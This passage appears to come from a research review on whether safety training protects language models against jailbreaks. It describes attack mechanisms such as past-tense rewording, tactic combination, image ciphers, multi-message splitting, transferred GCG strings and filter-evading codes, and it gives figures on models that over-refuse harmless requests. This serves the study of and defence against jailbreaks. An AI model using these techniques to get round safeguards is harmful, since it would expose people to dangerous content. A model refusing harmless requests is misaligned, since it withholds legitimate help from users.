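Training on refusal text alone strongly protected the models against PAIR and persuasion, but it also made them refuse many more harmless questions. The penalty corrected the over-refusal but removed much of the protection. Adding the losses on the two signals restored the protection and lowered over-refusal further. The last two rows differ only in those losses, so the objective changed the results of training on the same requests for both models. In the main comparison, harm scores for DeepInception, a fourth attack absent from training, also fell to 0.01 on both models.

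RepBend, another method that trains activations, had even lower harm scores than *HARC* on Qwen, but the model refused every harmless XSTest question.

CodeAttack is again the exception. Training on refusal text made both models more vulnerable to it, and the full method made them only modestly less vulnerable than the original models. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, CodeAttack's score fell further, from 0.69 to 0.24, while the scores for PAIR and persuasion fell below 0.01.

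The paper explains the CodeAttack result by saying that the prompts lie almost at right angles to both directions, so the loss hardly affects them. This can't be right as stated, because CodeAttack prompts were not in the training data and the loss never acted on them. If they had been, the loss would have affected them strongly, because a cosine changes fastest at a right angle. A simpler explanation is that training changed the model's response to prompts it already represented somewhat like the harmful requests in the training data, and CodeAttack prompts were too different.

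These tests used fixed prompts, not an attacker who adapted to *HARC*. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undid the protection. That would be surprising if the training had changed the model's whole understanding of harm, but not if it had strengthened a link between existing signals, which is how the paper describes the method.

### The experiment that would test variety directly

These methods show that a model can learn different things from the same requests. They don't show what happens inside a model as a developer adds attack styles, because none of them varies the number of styles while keeping the rest of the training the same. Intent-FT varied the number of disguised examples, but the new examples may also have added new styles. The comparison in *TRIDENT* varied the disguises on a fixed set of requests, but it measured only the models' answers.

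A direct test would combine the two kinds of measurement. Researchers would train copies of one model on the same harmful requests, disguised using one, five or twenty attack families. Each copy would get the same number of examples, equally strong attacks, and harmless requests in every style. Researchers would then measure the harmfulness direction on harmful and harmless requests from a family that none of the copies had seen. The best place to measure it is at the end of the request, because the Intent-FT result shows how much changing the form of the answers can affect measurements just before the reply. A reply-inversion test could check whether the direction still affected the model's judgment.

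If variety teaches harmful intent, the gap in harm signal between harmful and harmless requests in the unseen attack family should widen as the number of training families grows. Under the prior-recognition view, the gap should already exist in the copy trained on one family and change little after that, while refusals increase. If the models learn attack styles, the harm signal should rise for harmless requests too, or rise only when the unseen family resembles a training family.

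## Are there too many possible jailbreaks for training to cover?

Developers can train a model only on disguises that someone has already thought of, while attackers are free to invent more. This suggests an argument that adversarial training can never be enough:

1. Attackers can always make a disguise that is not in the training set.
2. Training protects a model only against disguises close to those in the training set.
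3. Therefore, some disguise that the training missed will always work.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Many defences learn from a sample of attacks and rely on the model to generalize from it, but attackers can try anything, so real attacks "will inevitably be out of distribution".

The conclusion follows only if attackers can always make a disguise that is very different from those in the training set, not just missing from it. The harmful-intent and attack-style views also disagree about whether training protects only against disguises similar to those it included, so assuming that it does means accepting most of the attack-style view.

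### New wordings and new mechanisms

New wordings are easy to make. If an attacker can write each of ten words in a prompt in three ways, the prompt has 3^10 = 59,049 versions. No developer could train on every version of every prompt, but training doesn't need to cover them all. Peng and colleagues trained a filter on one example of each attack strategy and some imitations, and it worked well on new wordings.

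It is less certain that attackers can always find new mechanisms, meaning new ways for a disguise to work. They have found several so far. Role-play and encoding were common by 2023, researchers reported the change of tense in 2024, and another group built a cipher out of coloured images in 2025. Models also keep gaining abilities, such as reading images and using software tools, and each one gives attackers another place to hide a request.

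But nobody has shown that the supply of new jailbreaks is endless. *JailbreaksOverTime* found that universal jailbreaks changed slowly. Most of the attacks whose effects researchers have measured inside models hid the harm, blocked the refusal, or did both. A new mechanism may only be another way of doing one of these things, and protection could then carry over to it.

### Combining twenty tactics

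Attackers can also combine tactics they already have. The number of ways to choose k tactics from 20 is 20!/(k!(20 − k)!), which gives:

| Tactics in the prompt | Possible sets |
|---|---|
| 2 | 190 |
| 3 | 1,140 |
| 4 | 4,845 |
| 5 | 15,504 |
| 6 | 38,760 |
| 7 | 77,520 |
| Total | 137,959 |

WildJailbreak's 82,728 disguised harmful requests are too few to include an example of every possible set of jailbreak tactics. If a model had to learn each set separately, attackers could easily find one it had not learned.

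Suppose instead that the model learns to identify the request behind each tactic and can combine these skills. Training then needs to cover only the 20 individual tactics. For example, someone might ask how vandals once cut down stop signs, put the question into a film scene, and translate the scene into Zulu. The model would translate the scene back, find the question in it, and recognize that an answer about the past would work just as well today.

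This reply assumes that the skills combine reliably. If the model recognizes each tactic 95% of the time, independently of the others, it recognizes both tactics in a pair about 90% of the time and all the tactics in a set of seven about 70% of the time. Combining familiar tactics can therefore help an attacker, but the model may also misunderstand a request that combines seven of them, or give a useless answer.

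The reply is weaker when an attacker invents a new tactic. A 21st tactic can be combined with one to six of the original 20 in 60,459 ways, and every combination includes a tactic that was missing from the model's training. A model that has learned only to undo the 20 familiar tactics might fail on all of these combinations, though training it to undo the new tactic as well could then protect it against them all.

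The model may refuse the new disguise without another lesson if the first 20 taught it to consider what its answer would lead to, rather than to recognize particular disguises. We can't find out which it learned by counting the possible combinations.

### A new tactic and its repair

Rephrasing requests in the past tense was one such tactic in 2024. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) rewrote 100 harmful requests as questions about the past and tried up to 20 versions of each. With GPT-4 as the judge, at least one version worked on GPT-4o for 88% of the requests, compared with 1% for direct requests. Part of that gap comes from the extra attempts, but a single past-tense version worked 57% of the time. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the rate after 20 attempts was 65%.

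The attack also worked on R2D2, which its developers had adversarially trained against GCG. The success rate rose from 23% for direct requests to 98% with the attack. Training against optimized strings evidently had not prepared the model for a change of tense, though it was already weak against direct requests.

Questions about the future worked less often. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they succeeded for 5% of requests, compared with 53% for questions about the past. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about the future, or that models may be more likely to treat questions about history as harmless.

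OpenAI's early reasoning models provide some support for the second explanation. The attack succeeded for 78% of requests on o1-preview, though many of the model's answers were less specific. In summaries of its reasoning during successful attacks, the model acknowledged that the request might be harmful, but often decided to answer because the question was historical.

The researchers then tried to repair GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned it to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, and tested it on 50 others. The number of refusals stayed the same, but they mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation. They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about the same subjects as the harmful ones:

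| Refusals as a share of the training data | Past-tense attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to protect the model on new requests, so a small amount of training can largely close a gap like this. However, the mixture that stopped every attack also made the model refuse more than a fifth of the harmless requests. The mildest mixture had little effect on harmless requests but left a quarter of the attacks working.

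Training on harmless questions about the past, matched to the harmful ones, might have reduced this over-refusal. The harmless examples the researchers added were general conversations, and the over-refusal test did not focus on questions about the past either. The repaired model might therefore refuse a historian's questions about past crimes much more often than the table suggests.

### Rewordings that are not meant as attacks

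The coverage argument assumes that attackers have to move away from the training data. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, looked for failures much closer to it. For each of 100 harmful requests, they had language models write about 1,000 related, natural-sounding questions, without telling the models to try to get around a refusal.

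GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the 100 original requests. When the researchers asked each one 100 times with some randomness in the replies, three got at least one harmful answer. With the related questions, 89% did. In a talk about the study, *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, Addepalli (2025) put this figure above 90%.

The written summary of the talk misreports this as GPT-4o complying with over 90% of the reworded requests. On average, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to about 36 of the 1,000 questions for each request, or 3.6%. At least ten questions worked for 68% of the requests, and at least 100 worked for only 8%.

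GPT-4o's safety training carried over to the vast majority of these questions, but an attacker could still get a harmful answer on almost every subject. If every question had the same 3.6% chance of working, 100 questions would produce at least one success about 97% of the time. But some requests were much easier to reword than others, so even 1,000 questions produced at least one success only 89% of the time.

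This weakens the coverage argument as evidence about what models learn. Its conclusion can be true even if training protects against disguises very different from those it included, because a model that generalizes widely can still make occasional mistakes on any kind of attack. So the existence of a working jailbreak for every model doesn't show that models only memorize attack styles.

Some of the successful questions may also have asked for something milder or more general than the original request, and the judge rated the answer to the new question. But simple paraphrases, which should stay closer to the original, also worked at least once for 67% of the requests.

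### The same request in a different structure

A fairer test changes only the form of a request and keeps its meaning. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs et al., 2025) proposes the standard that a model that responds safely to one version of a request should respond safely to every other version with the same meaning. The versions can differ in language, for example, or in whether the user sends the text in one message or several. The standard leaves out attacks that add new arguments or instructions, which can change what the prompt means.

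The models they tested, mostly from 2024, did not meet it. Across the models that could read images, attacks succeeded 16.4% of the time with a single image and 28.4% with the same content spread over several. For text, the averages were closer, at 21.0% for one message and 24.1% for several, but the averages leave out larger differences. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when the researchers split them over several messages and 8.3% worked only as a single message, so protection against one structure didn't guarantee protection against another.

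The paper's defence shows why this happened in at least one model. GPT-4o first rewrites a prompt, including any images, as a plain English instruction, and then responds to that instruction. If it refuses, the user receives the refusal. Otherwise, it answers the original prompt. Broomfield and colleagues tested this on the two kinds of image attack that had worked best on GPT-4o:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
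|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 13% |
| Rewriting in plain English | 6% | 17% |
| NeMo Guardrails, an existing safety system | 7% | 42% |

GPT-4o did both the rewriting and the refusing, so it could work out what most of these prompts asked for and recognize the harm once the request was in plain English. When it answered directly, it often didn't do both together. Much as in the 20-tactic example, the model has the skills but doesn't combine them unless something makes it do so.

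A developer may not need to train on every structure for disguises like these, because making the model restate the request covers many of them at once, much as Intent-FT's statements of intent did. But this works only if the model can decode the disguise, and it would help less with past-tense requests, which are still questions about history when restated plainly. The researchers also used fixed attacks, while a real attacker could try to make the rewriting step produce something harmless.

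One of their results looks more like learned suspicion of a style. When the researchers used coloured images as a cipher and spread them over several files, only 1% of harmful requests worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the model also refused 69% of harmless requests in a test that used this cipher and another image format.

### Old attacks on newer models

If developers protect models only against attacks they have seen, old attacks should stop working while new ones succeed, and there are signs of this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GCG strings developed on another model worked for 47% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% on GPT-4o, even though rewording requests in the past tense easily defeated GPT-4o. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), transferred GCG attacks succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-3.5, 13% on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4. Another transferred attack still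 worked on Claude Sonnet 4 for 44% of requests when allowed all its attempts.

An old attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to training against it. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) developed attacks separately against four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. Each run tried about 10,000 prompts and kept the best one for each combination of strategy, encoding and category of harm, using six strategies and six encodings (including plain text). Mitra then tried the prompts saved from each generation on the other three.

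Between 12.3% and 33.7% of the saved prompts got a harmful answer from the model they were made for, compared with 1.4% to 7.9% on other generations. Undisguised requests succeeded 4.6% to 11.3% of the time, so the transferred attacks had lost most or all of their advantage.

A simple explanation is that the search found prompts that suited one particular model, which is in line with Chang and colleagues' results. Google fixing each generation's weaknesses before releasing the next wouldn't fully explain this, because attacks made for newer models also rarely worked on older ones, and Google can't have trained Gemma 1 on attacks made for Gemma 4.

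Newer models were not always safer. Attacks developed against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time, compared with 19.0% for Gemma 2 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. Gemma 3 did worse than both in every run, but three runs per model are too few to show a statistically significant difference. The judge was also a small model, and when a larger model checked a sample of the answers it had labelled harmful, the larger model agreed on only 74%.

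The coverage argument has trouble explaining why success rates differed so much by subject. On Gemma 4, attacks seeking misinformation succeeded 53% of the time, though this varied widely between runs. Attacks seeking help with cybercrime succeeded 2% of the time, and those about chemical and biological harm never did. The search could use the same strategies and encodings for every subject, so if unfamiliar disguises were the main weakness, they should have worked on more subjects. Gemma 4 may not treat much misinformation as harmful, or Google may have trained it more thoroughly on the other subjects.

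### Attackers who study the defence

The transferred attacks understate the danger because real attackers can adapt to the model they target. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, using automated search, reinforcement learning, gradient-based methods and a competition with over 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although success rates in the original evaluations were mostly near zero.

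Three of the defences changed the model through training. Attacks succeeded on every HarmBench request against circuit breakers and in every case tested against StruQ. Against Meta SecAlign, they succeeded 96% of the time, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't generalize. They add that in earlier work on image classifiers, adversarial training gave meaningful robustness only when developers optimized new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack they optimized.

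These failures are limited evidence about diverse adversarial training, because none of the 12 defences was a chat model trained to refuse jailbreaks in many styles and to answer harmless requests in the same styles. StruQ and Meta SecAlign defend against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads for a user. The model has to work out whose instructions to follow, which is a different problem from recognizing a harmful request. Circuit breakers target jailbreaks, but Li and colleagues classed them as a defence not trained against particular attacks.

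The study also didn't measure how difficult the attacks were. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker large computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail. In a direct comparison on some of the defences, the human participants as a group succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

### How much work does a jailbreak take?

A defence can improve a lot without stopping every attack. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker needs ten attempts on average. If the chance falls to 0.1%, the average rises to 1,000. A determined attacker still succeeds eventually, but it takes 100 times as much work.

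In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, said its testers had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had examined. For requests about biological misuse, it also compared how long it took to jailbreak two systems released six months apart. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the later one took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak.

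That is roughly a fortyfold increase, but it covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on AISI's testing, reported that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone with an open-weight model can switch off its filters and cheaply remove its trained refusals.

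In data from a public competition, more capable models were not reliably harder to break, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the differences in robustness mainly to how much work developers put into their defences. This suggests that understanding requests better isn't enough to make a model refuse harmful ones. However, the competition tested attacks on AI agents, which may differ from ordinary jailbreaks.

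Attackers were still finding universal jailbreaks in 2026. In February, AISI announced an automated technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that generates them against the best-defended systems. If automation replaces expert labour, the number of hours experts need to break a system will become a less useful measure of its security.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that spring with what it called its strongest safeguards to date. The Decoder reported that AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including those in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The difference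 between these six hours and the earlier seven is not evidence of a decline, because the systems and subjects were different.

### The model or its filters?

The hours in AISI's tests measure the defences of a whole system. A commercial chatbot usually combines a model that refuses harmful requests with separate filters that check the conversation, and its developer may also ban suspicious users. AISI says the improvement on biological misuse followed work on both safety training and monitoring, so we can't tell from its figures how much of the increase in hours came from the model's own refusals. A model that had only memorized a list of attack styles could still be part of a well-defended system if the filters were good.

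Filters can also create weaknesses that the model alone would not have. AISI points out that an attacker and a capable model can communicate in a language or code that a weaker filter doesn't understand. This resembles mismatched generalization, except that the mismatch is between two systems instead of within one model.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques. It also says that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests, so a general increase in caution is unlikely to explain the improvement.

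These are OpenAI's own results, and they don't show whether Astra learned to recognize harm more generally or learned more attack styles. OpenAI's system card says the company tests Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing and against new automated attacks. Only the new attacks could help settle this, and only if they differ enough from the ones in training. OpenAI still uses safety classifiers and offline monitoring to catch harmful requests that Astra doesn't refuse.
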